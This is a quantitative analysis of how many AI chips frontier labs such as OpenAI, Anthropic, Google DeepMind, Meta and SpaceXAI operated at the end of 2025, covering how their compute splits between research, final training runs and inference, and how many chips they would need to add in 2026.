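OpenAI had about 1.08 million physical GPUs, of which about 640,000 would be Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells. With 1.48 Hoppers per Blackwell, the average chip is rated at 1.62 H100e (4.01 ÷ 2.48), and dividing OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e by that rating gives the total.

I calculated this figure from Epoch AI's chip mix; neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published it. Applying the same mix to the 90% range gives 770,000 to 1.35 million GPUs. The true range is wider because the mix is also uncertain.

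The same arithmetic suggests that Anthropic had at least as many physical chips as OpenAI, although its fleet was about a third smaller in H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably drew a little over half of Anthropic's power. At 871 watts each, that is about 820,000 chips. If the rest of the fleet drew as much power per chip as OpenAI's, it would add nearly 400,000, for a total of about 1.2 million. The fleet was smaller in H100e because a Trainium2 has only about a quarter of the arithmetic speed of a GB200.

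SpaceXAI had about 340,000 GPUs in its own data centers at the end of 2025, plus perhaps tens of thousands that it rented.

### Anthropic's mixed fleet

In 2025 Anthropic rented Trainiums, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia's sales are a poor guide to what chips it had. By 2026 Anthropic was also using AMD GPUs, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

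The starting figure for Anthropic is also less reliable than the one for OpenAI. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI was estimating a rival's capacity and had an interest in making it look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Trainium2s provide about 754 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia GPUs and TPUs are similarly efficient, so the model treats them as one group with 977 H100e per megawatt. If Trainium2s drew 52% of the power, the average was about 865 H100e per megawatt, and 1,377 megawatts supported 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power figure in the memo.

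Unusually, Anthropic's chips can also be estimated from the data centers that hold them. Project Rainier is Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with data centers full of Trainium chips. By the end of 2025, its Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2s, or 470,000 H100e, and had an IT power of over 600 megawatts. Anthropic probably also uses another large Amazon site, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, though the evidence for this is weaker. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone. It also rented many TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so a total of over a million H100e is plausible.

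OpenAI's fleet is harder to check this way because it is spread over more sites. Stargate, OpenAI's own data center program, then had only one campus operating, and it was less powerful than the one in Indiana.

In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total number of Trainium2s from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after replacing guesses based on Project Rainier with figures from Amazon (*Changelog*, 2026). If Trainium2s drew half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using about 58% of all of them. That share is reasonable for by far the largest outside customer, but it leaves limited room for the Trainium part of Anthropic's fleet to be much bigger.

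### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, yet the memo put Anthropic's power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, that its chips may have been cheaper, or that the figures may cover different things.

Anthropic has since published better data on its spending in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It published the filing on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense at $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research page, puts it at $4.38 billion for the first nine months,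 so Anthropic spent $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

If the reported $6.8 billion for the full year covers the same costs, $2.4 billion is left for the fourth quarter. The filing also implies about $3.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so by New Year Anthropic was probably spending around $11.5 billion a year, a little under half of OpenAI's rate at the time. Late growth therefore closes only a small part of the gap between 42% and 74%.

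Cheaper chips could explain much of the rest. A fleet of 1.19 million H100e would have cost Anthropic about $1.10 per H100e-hour, roughly 30% less than OpenAI would have paid for its 1.74 million. That gap is plausible for a fleet with so many Trainiums and TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although a customer like Anthropic also pays for the cloud company's profit margin.

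The top of the range, 1.72 million H100e, is harder to defend because it would mean Anthropic paid only about $0.76 per H100e-hour. At the bottom, 842,000 H100e, the price would be about $1.56, close to the market price for Nvidia chips. The filing is therefore compatible with the central estimate, but it fits a fleet somewhat below that estimate better than one well above it.

There is no power figure for Anthropic for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by December Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. The filing fits this estimate well, since spending in the first half of 2025 ran at $4.7 billion a year.

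### How much of Google's capacity does DeepMind use?

For Google and Meta, the size of the company's fleet is less of a problem than the share that goes to its AI lab.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, with 3.7 million in TPUs and the rest in Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of this capacity, or 3.4 million H100e, was running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves Google Cloud, but didn't specify whether this meant half of the power, the money or the arithmetic speed.

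The split doesn't determine DeepMind's share, because both halves include some of DeepMind's work. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers such as Anthropic, but it also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for businesses. The other half of the capacity serves DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with advertising, search, maps and other products that may not use DeepMind's models.

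The central guess is that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. The average is 46%, or about 1.6 million of the 3.4 million H100e. The plausible range for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%.

Other evidence suggests a large share but doesn't narrow the estimate much. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion on a category of shared costs that consists mostly of AI research, compared with OpenAI's entire research and development budget of $19 billion. Google also pays less for computing because it designs its own chips and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had on the order of one million H100e for research alone.

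SemiAnalysis has estimated that about 40% of all Google's capacity went to training at DeepMind. With Gemini's consumer products added, DeepMind could need more than the half of capacity that Google uses internally, leaving nothing for Google's other products. Either the estimate is too high or the 50-50 split doesn't mean what it seems to.

The 2024 figure is much less reliable because Google gave no split for that year. The estimate assumes that DeepMind's share was between 25% and 75%, which Epoch AI itself calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

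### Meta's recommender systems

Meta's AI lab competes for chips with the company's recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements. These systems are now large neural networks, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Meta could justify giving them many chips even if it weren't developing chatbots.

Meta's AI lab used an estimated 52% of the company's running chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 33% to 81%, but the evidence is thin. Industry analysts put the share going to recommenders at 50% to 60% in mid-2025, but only in a passing remark on a podcast. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the capacity Meta added that year to the lab.

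Meta also said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its core business rather than generative AI. This limits the lab's share only slightly, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. If 70% of capital spending went to AI, and the core business took 51% of the total, including the 30% unrelated to AI, recommenders would take 21% of the total, or only 30% of the AI spending.

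The lab may also have rented some capacity. Meta signed large contracts with several cloud companies in late 2025, but little of that capacity seems to have been available by the end of the year. The accounts of CoreWeave, one of those companies, imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI adds only about 90,000 H100e for rented chips.

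The only firm evidence for the 2024 estimate is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built late that year and said it would use to train frontier models. The lab's fleet was therefore very likely larger than that, but the central estimate of 248,000 still depends on a guess about how Meta divided its chips between the lab and its recommender systems.

### SpaceXAI and the Colossus sites

SpaceXAI's fleet is the easiest to estimate because most of it was at two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has disclosed how many chips each site has. The main uncertainty is when each group of chips started working.

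The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 were running in September 2024. Another 100,000 Hoppers were running by February 2025, probably about two-thirds of them by the end of 2024. Colossus 1 was complete by the end of 2025, with 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had opened by October with 110,000 GB200s, adding 278,000 H100e for a total of 554,000.

A second group of 110,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 was running by April 2026. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of them were running by the end of 2025, although its analysis of satellite images suggests that the site had not yet expanded in January 2026. SpaceX's filings give a capacity of 1.0 GW for 31 March 2026 but no figure for the end of 2025.

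The central estimate also includes about 61,000 H100e that SpaceXAI rented or had at smaller sites. Epoch AI's launch article gives SpaceXAI's total as 615,000 H100e rather than 635,000. The lower number equals the sum of 554,000 and 61,000, which excludes all of the second group at Colossus 2. With either total, SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five on the central estimates.

### Chips that cloud companies use to run a lab's models

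Customers can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft as well as directly from OpenAI, and Anthropic's through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It is debatable whether the chips that run the models for these cloud services count as part of the lab's fleet. They help the lab earn money, but the lab may not control them and may be unable to switch them to research.

The estimates treat the two companies differently because the companies' own accounting differs. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from the products Microsoft hosted and did not pay for the chips they ran on, so its power and spending figures probably exclude those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Its fleet at the end of 2025 would then be about 2.2 million H100e, or 2.6 million at most. Since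 April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of this revenue, which weakens the case for counting the chips.

Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models and counts all the sales as its own revenue, so its 1.19 million H100e already includes those chips. In May, Epoch AI suggested adding 25% to Anthropic's total as well, but the September estimates no longer include that addition.

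These chips probably made up about 10% of Anthropic's fleet, but this estimate is uncertain. Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. If this was 20% to 40% of what customers paid, the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. The 10% estimate assumes sales of about $1 billion, and sales of $1.8 billion would bring it closer to 20%. OpenAI has argued that Anthropic's $30 billion annual revenue rate in early 2026 would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. If so, cloud partners handled more than a quarter of Anthropic's sales by then.

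This can matter only to a limited extent for Anthropic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. The share for serving customers through cloud partners must be smaller.

In the table, OpenAI has about 1.5 times Anthropic's capacity, but its lead grows when partner-run chips are treated the same way for both labs. The ratio is about 1.6 if those chips are excluded for both and about 1.8 if they are included. This is less of a problem for DeepMind's total, because the estimate includes the chips that Google Cloud uses to run Gemini.

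It makes sense to leave out chips that a lab can't redirect when estimating how much research the lab can do, but to include them when estimating how many chips it takes to serve the lab's models to everyone who pays for them.

### Fleets in 2026

All five labs' fleets have changed a lot since December 2025, and the figures for 2026 are rougher. SpaceXAI's fleet no longer includes everything at Colossus, because in May SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. By mid-year the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves at most 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, and Google was due to start renting another 280,000 in October.

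In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e from Colossus 1 and about 200,000 from the expansion of Project Rainier. Adding these to the estimate for the end of 2025 gives nearly 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, not counting Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 or any other new capacity.

The amended filing suggests that the total has risen further. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, according to Sacra, nearly five times the figure for a year earlier. At $1.30 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 1.8 to 3.4 million H100e throughout the quarter. The lower half of that range looks more likely, because about $5 billion went on expensive short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). More chips were still arriving. FutureSearch puts the cost of Anthropic's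 SpaceX chips alone at $3.1 billion a month once delivery is complete in December.

Google's supply has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025. However, some of these chips will go to Anthropic and other customers, and many were probably not yet running when the quarter ended.

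The best available figure for OpenAI is a forecast from May, when some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI kept its existing chips and filled the new capacity with Blackwells, it would have between 5 and 7 million H100e. Its power would have to roughly triple in a year, as OpenAI reported it did in both 2024 and 2025.

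## Why is a lab's fleet so much larger than its largest training run needs?

A frontier training run uses part of a lab's fleet for part of a year. The other chips run experiments, train models that the lab never releases, generate training data and process customers' requests. In 2024, final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget and about 7% of its whole computing budget.

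### What else the chips do

A lab needs chips for experiments as well as for final training runs and inference. Denain and Wu point out that final runs are only the last step of a long and expensive search. Before a lab commits tens of thousands of chips for months, its researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training method on small models and then on larger ones, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. Each experiment is small next to the final run, but there are many of them. A hundred experiments, each 1% of the size of the final run, take as many chip-hours as the run itself.

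Some research computing goes into large models that the lab never releases. Meta used roughly 37 million chip-hours on Llama 4 Behemoth, and none of them count towards a final training run because Meta never released the model. Final runs' share of computing therefore depends partly on which models a lab decides to release.

Labs also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data, for new ones. This work and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (RL) are both inference, but their cost counts as research. When a company's accounts separate research from inference, "inference" usually means serving customers, and much of the computing under "research" may be running models rather than training them.

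The other big use of the fleet is serving users, including subscribers, businesses that pay by the token and, especially at OpenAI, a very large number of people who pay nothing.

Finally, a lab's own staff use its models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would multiply use by 4,096 in a year, and the use could still be small even after many doublings. In one large project at Anthropic, according to Sacra, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours of searching biological data. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest list price Sacra gives, that comes to $10,500, while Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

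### How much research computing goes into final runs?

Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | Releases counted | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
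|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The releases are counted one quarter later than the spending because a company pays for a model's training some months before the model comes out. This lag determines the result for OpenAI. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024 and came out in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges is about 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours, at a cost of $390 million. That is most of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. Matching 2024 spending to 2024 releases would leave out GPT-4.5 and lower the share to perhaps 2%.

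The $5 billion figure is also uncertain. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training in 2024, plus $1 billion as one year's portion of a research expense that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it added $2 billion for research to the $3 billion for training. If the expense was spread over three years, research would come to $3 billion, and the share for final runs would fall from 9.6% to 8%. The reports were based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter was still a projection.

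For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from the number of operations in each final run and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s at 25% utilization takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu didn't know the real utilization or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Each time, they used the same price and the same utilization for every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This keeps the range of results wide, because errors for different models can't cancel out.

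MiniMax's 22.6% share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share is 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That understates the share for the rest of MiniMax's work, because the research spending still includes Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's share is somewhat too high, because its $216 million in research spending covers only computing services from other companies, not hardware that Z.ai owned.

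With only three companies, differences of ten percentage points between them could easily be noise. But final runs do seem to have taken well under half of research spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

### Money, arithmetic and chip-hours

Final runs account for a larger share of a lab's FLOP than of its spending, because they keep their chips busy while experiments lose more time to setup, debugging, failed jobs and waiting for the next run. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money and reach 35% utilization, while other research takes 90% and reaches only 15%. Final runs then do 0.10 × 35 ÷ (0.10 × 35 + 0.90 × 15), or 21%, of the FLOP.

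The spending share is more useful for counting chips because a lab pays for a rented chip even when it sits idle, and nobody else can use it in the meantime. If a lab pays the same hourly price for all its chips, shares of spending and shares of chip-hours are identical. OpenAI probably didn't pay the same price for all its chips in 2024, which matters below.

### Research and inference

Research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and a little under half in 2025. At Anthropic, research's share of the budget seems to have risen.

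| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $7.5 billion | about $8.8 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $6.0 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 67% |

None of these splits comes directly from a published account. A later press report put OpenAI's 2024 inference and hosting costs at $2.4 billion rather than $1.8 billion, which would lower the research share to about two-thirds.

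The 2025 figure for OpenAI comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?*, in which Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) start with OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after inference costs, which implies $8.8 billion of inference costs. Subtracting that from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion leaves $7.5 billion for research. Elsewhere in the article, they assume that 40% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, which would make research 60%. They raised their inference estimate in March 2026, so the 40% may be left over from the earlier version.

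Free users explain much of why research took a smaller share of OpenAI's computing budget than of Anthropic's in 2025. According to press reports that Sevilla and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users and roughly the same amount on free users. Without free users, research would have been about 62% of OpenAI's computing budget, close to Anthropic's 60%.

Epoch AI derived Anthropic's split for 2025 in a similar way. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training, and a 40% margin on expected revenue of $4.5 billion implies $2.7 billion for inference. Anthropic's filing later confirmed the revenue, at $4.6 billion, but not the margin. The smaller Chinese companies served far fewer customers relative to their research, which took 79% of MiniMax's computing budget in the first three quarters of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half.

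The main cost figure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing, which EconoTimes gives as $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, combines research and inference. Downing's analysis of the filing put serving customers at less than a third of computing costs, so Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on inference and received $16.3 billion from customers. That is more than $5 of revenue for each dollar spent on inference, compared with about $1.70 in 2025. Better prices and more efficient models could explain some of the increase. But the figures for the two years come from different kinds of source, and Anthropic may have divided costs between research and inference differently.

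The split between serving customers and other work may also have changed after the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs rose to $9.86 billion, including $5 billion for short-term capacity. If it used all the short-term capacity for customers and divided the rest as before, serving customers could have accounted for up to two-thirds of the total. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing omits the number of tokens Anthropic processes and how much of its contracted capacity is delivered or in use. Either figure would help outsiders check the split.

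### Peak chips and yearly chip-hours

A training run that needs 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours, as many as about 24,700 chips provide in a year. The lab needs all 100,000 chips at the same time, preferably close together, but it can use them for other work during the other nine months.

During its training run, GPT-4.5 probably took up a much larger share of OpenAI's fleet than its share of the year's chip-hours. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later, it averaged about 214,000 over 2024 and stood at about 200,000 around the middle of the run. A run on 63,000 H100s would have occupied almost a third of the fleet at that point, but used only a tenth of the year's chip-hours. Given Epoch AI's range for the size of the cluster, the share of the fleet would have been between a fifth and a half.

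Training can therefore take "10% of compute" over a year even if one run uses half the lab's chips for a few weeks. For the same reason, the ratio of a lab's fleet to its largest run doesn't show how the lab divides its computing. Meta's fleet at the end of 2024 was about eight times the size of the Behemoth run, but the run lasted perhaps seven weeks, so it would have used much less than an eighth of a year's chip-hours.

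### From one run to a whole fleet

To get from a run to a fleet, we need the run's chip-hours, the share of research that goes to final runs, and the share of the fleet that does research. Take the run of 100,000 H100s for 90 days, and suppose it is the lab's only final run that year. Suppose also that final runs take 10% of research chip-hours and that research takes half of all chip-hours. Then

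100,000 × (90 ÷ 365) ÷ 0.10 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 493,000.

The lab uses an average of 247,000 H100e for research and 493,000 in total. Because frontier fleets grow so quickly, the year-end fleet is much larger than the average. If a fleet grows steadily and quadruples over the year, about the rate Epoch AI gives for OpenAI, it ends the year at 1.85 times its average size, or 912,000 H100e in this example. That is about nine times the 100,000 chips used for the training run.

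| Change from the base case | Average fleet, H100e | Year-end fleet, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 493,000 | 912,000 |
| Final runs take 5% of research | 986,000 | 1.82 million |
| Final runs take 20% of research | 247,000 | 456,000 |
| Research takes 30% of the fleet | 822,000 | 1.52 million |
| Research takes 70% of the fleet | 352,000 | 651,000 |
| The run lasts 180 days | 986,000 | 1.82 million |
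| Fleet grows 2.5 times, not 4 | 493,000 | 753,000 |
| 5% of research and 30% of the fleet | 1.64 million | 3.04 million |
| 20% of research and 70% of the fleet | 176,000 | 326,000 |

The share of research that goes to final runs affects the estimate most, because its plausible values differ by a factor of four. Varying both shares together changes the estimated fleet size by a factor of more than nine for the same training run. A fleet estimate scaled up from one training run therefore deserves little weight.

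The method can also give impossible answers for short runs. With the shares in the last row, a 30-day run on 100,000 chips implies an average fleet of 59,000, fewer than the run itself uses. A lab needs enough chips for its peak use and enough chip-hours for the year.

Separate estimates of OpenAI's 2024 fleet provide a test of this calculation. At about $2.10 per chip-hour, the $480 million spent on final runs covers roughly 226 million chip-hours, or 25,800 chips working all year. Dividing by 9.6% and then by 74% gives an average fleet of about 366,000 H100e, which is 70% more than the 214,000 estimated from OpenAI's electrical power.

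The most likely cause of the gap is price. Epoch AI valued the final runs at roughly the market rate for renting H100s, but the research budget is what OpenAI paid. OpenAI's computing bill of $6.8 billion, spread over 214,000 H100e, comes to about $3.60 per H100e-hour. OpenAI still had many older A100s, which cost more for the same amount of arithmetic, and it may also have had expensive older contracts. If price explains the gap, final runs took about 16% of OpenAI's research chip-hours but only 9.6% of the money. The fleet may also have been larger than the power figures suggest, in which case the right share is between 9.6% and 16%.

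There is no good public estimate of the size of OpenAI's final runs in 2025, but its fleet gives a rough idea. The fleet averaged about 900,000 H100e that year. If research took 46% of it and final runs took 10% to 16% of research compute, the year's compute for final runs would have been enough to keep 170,000 to 270,000 H100e busy for 90 days. Grok 4, the largest known run, would have needed about 114,000. However, the 10% to 16% share is from 2024, and labs did much more RL in 2025, which may have raised it.

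### Agents and the demand for inference

The split between research and inference also depends on how customers use the models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents now dominate traffic on commercial inference services. In April 2026, OpenAI's business customers began to spend more on its agents than on ChatGPT.

Li estimates that in one year the world's capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 and its 8-bit computing power by a factor of 2.6, so each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A lab whose fleet changed in the same way could serve 4.6 times as much agent work without taking chips away from research.

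Whether that is enough depends on demand. If a lab devoted 30% of its fleet to agents and demand grew tenfold in a year, it would have to raise that share to 65% or turn customers away. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents with long sessions. It expects prices for the best models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. A lab can limit its need for inference chips by charging more or by serving a model that needs fewer of them, so demand for tokens at today's prices is a poor guide to how many chips it must have.

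### Is inference a need or a choice?

OpenAI and Anthropic have to run inference to stay at the frontier, because the money for their chips has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers. A lab with other funding could train the best model without letting anyone use it. A government could pay for the chips, and Google and Meta could pay for them out of advertising revenue.

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered its inference and part of its research, and investors paid for the rest. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that during GPT-5's four months as the company's main model, OpenAI earned $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the $5 billion it had spent on research and development, including staff, in the four months before the release. Serving people for free widened the immediate gap, though free users can become subscribers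 or see advertisements.

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing, including research, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, so its sales covered all of its research. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but only because of a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations in shares.

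Inference chips are also useful for research. When Reflection trained Beam, 82% of the chips in the RL stage were generating attempts, which is much the same work as answering customers. Agents that write code and run experiments need the same kind of capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If that works, a lab's own agents will compete with its customers for chips, and a large inference fleet will still be useful for research even if customer demand falls.

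Moving chips between the two takes some effort. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. Even with such software, a lab may not be able to redirect the chips that serve customers who buy through cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

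Anthropic also typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how many customers it will have. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to pay whether or not the seats are full. A lab that overestimates demand can give the spare chips to researchers. If it underestimates demand, it has to take chips from research, limit its customers or pay more for short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

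A lab would need a large fleet even if it had no customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 800,000 H100e for research and Anthropic had about 720,000, if each lab's fleet was divided in the same proportions as its spending that year. These estimates are rough because the spending shares cover the whole year, while the fleet sizes are for a single date. OpenAI's total fleet was almost 50% larger than Anthropic's, and most of the difference was in chips that served customers.

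## How many chips must a leading lab add each year to keep pace?

In 2025, OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100e to its fleet, and the other four leading labs added between 0.4 and 1.2 million each. A lab that keeps growing at the same rate must add more each year, because it starts from a larger fleet. To quadruple its capacity again in 2026, OpenAI would have to add about 5.2 million H100e, or about two million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

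### The arithmetic of a growing fleet

A lab's yearly additions depend on the size of its fleet, how fast the fleet grows, and how many chips the lab stops using:

additions = (growth factor − 1) × fleet at the start of the year + retirements

A lab that starts the year with 1 million H100e and triples its capacity by the end has to add 2 million. If it also gives up 50,000 H100e of old chips during the year, it has to add 2.05 million. For a lab that rents, the chips it gives up include working ones whose rental contracts have ended.

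The number of chips a lab must add depends heavily on how fast its fleet grows. Quadrupling a fleet takes 50% more new chips than tripling it, and three times as many as doubling it.

Additions here are chips that start running during the year. A lab or its cloud company has to buy more than that, because of the deployment lag. Suppose a fleet quadruples every year and each chip takes three months to install. The chips bought in a calendar year then start running between April and the following March. That is 4^(1/4), or 1.41, times as many chips as start running in the calendar year. Adding 5.2 million H100e would mean buying about 7.4 million.

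### What the leading labs added in 2025

Subtracting each lab's fleet at the end of 2024 from its fleet a year later gives its additions for 2025, after any retirements.

| Lab | Added in 2025, H100e | Approximate 90% range | Physical chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.36 million | 0.86 to 1.82 million | about 690,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.16 million | 0.49 to 2.15 million | at least 460,000 |
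| Anthropic | 0.98 million | 0.62 to 1.51 million | about 1 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.75 million | 0.29 to 1.40 million | at least 300,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.43 million | 0.37 to 0.59 million | about 170,000, plus rented chips |

The ranges combine Epoch AI's ranges for the two dates, on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. This assumption probably makes OpenAI's range a little too wide. For example, if OpenAI's power figures include cooling, the estimates for both years are too high, and part of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors were fully shared, the range would be 0.97 to 1.71 million.

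The counts of physical chips are rougher. OpenAI had about 640,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025. If nearly all of its 384,000 H100e a year earlier were Hoppers, it added about 260,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells in 2025. Anthropic added more chips than OpenAI but less capacity, because most of its new chips were probably Trainium2s.

SpaceXAI finished installing the Hoppers at Colossus 1 and added about 140,000 Blackwells across its two sites. The mix of chips at DeepMind and Meta is too uncertain to give more than a lower limit on how many they added, which assumes that every new chip was as fast as a GB200.

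### Quadrupling again in 2026

Epoch AI suggested in May that OpenAI and Anthropic would each increase their capacity about fourfold in 2026. For OpenAI, that means

(4 − 1) × 1.74 million = 5.22 million H100e,

or 2.06 million GB200s at 2.53 H100e each. Uncertainty about the starting fleet alone gives a range of 3.8 to 6.6 million H100e, or 1.5 to 2.6 million GB200s. If the fleet only triples, OpenAI needs 3.5 million H100e.

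At 2,090 watts each, 2.06 million GB200s would draw 4.3 GW and bring OpenAI's total to about 6.3 GW. That is more than the 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026 in the outside forecasts behind Epoch AI's suggestion. If OpenAI reached 5 to 6 GW by adding only GB200s, it would add 3.7 to 4.9 million H100e, and its fleet would grow by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8.

Spending offers another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified on 5 May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). At $1.50 per H100e-hour, running one H100e for a year costs $13,140, so $50 billion pays for an average of 3.8 million H100e. A fleet that grows steadily from 1.74 million to 6.96 million has almost exactly that average:

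1.74 million × (4 − 1) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 3.77 million.

But the match depends on the price. If OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and was spending $24 billion a year, it was paying about $1.57 per H100e-hour. Newer chips usually make computing cheaper, but Epoch AI reported in May that the price of GPU time had risen about 30% that year. OpenAI's older contracts may have protected it from some of the increase. But if its fleet quadruples in a year, most of the chips at the end of the year are new, and the older contracts may not cover them.

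| Average price per H100e-hour | Average fleet that $50 billion pays for | Growth in 2026 | Additions, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 4.4 million | 5.1× | 7.2 million |
| $1.50 | 3.8 million | 4.1× | 5.3 million |
| $1.75 | 3.3 million | 3.2× | 3.7 million |
| $2.00 | 2.9 million | 2.5× | 2.6 million |

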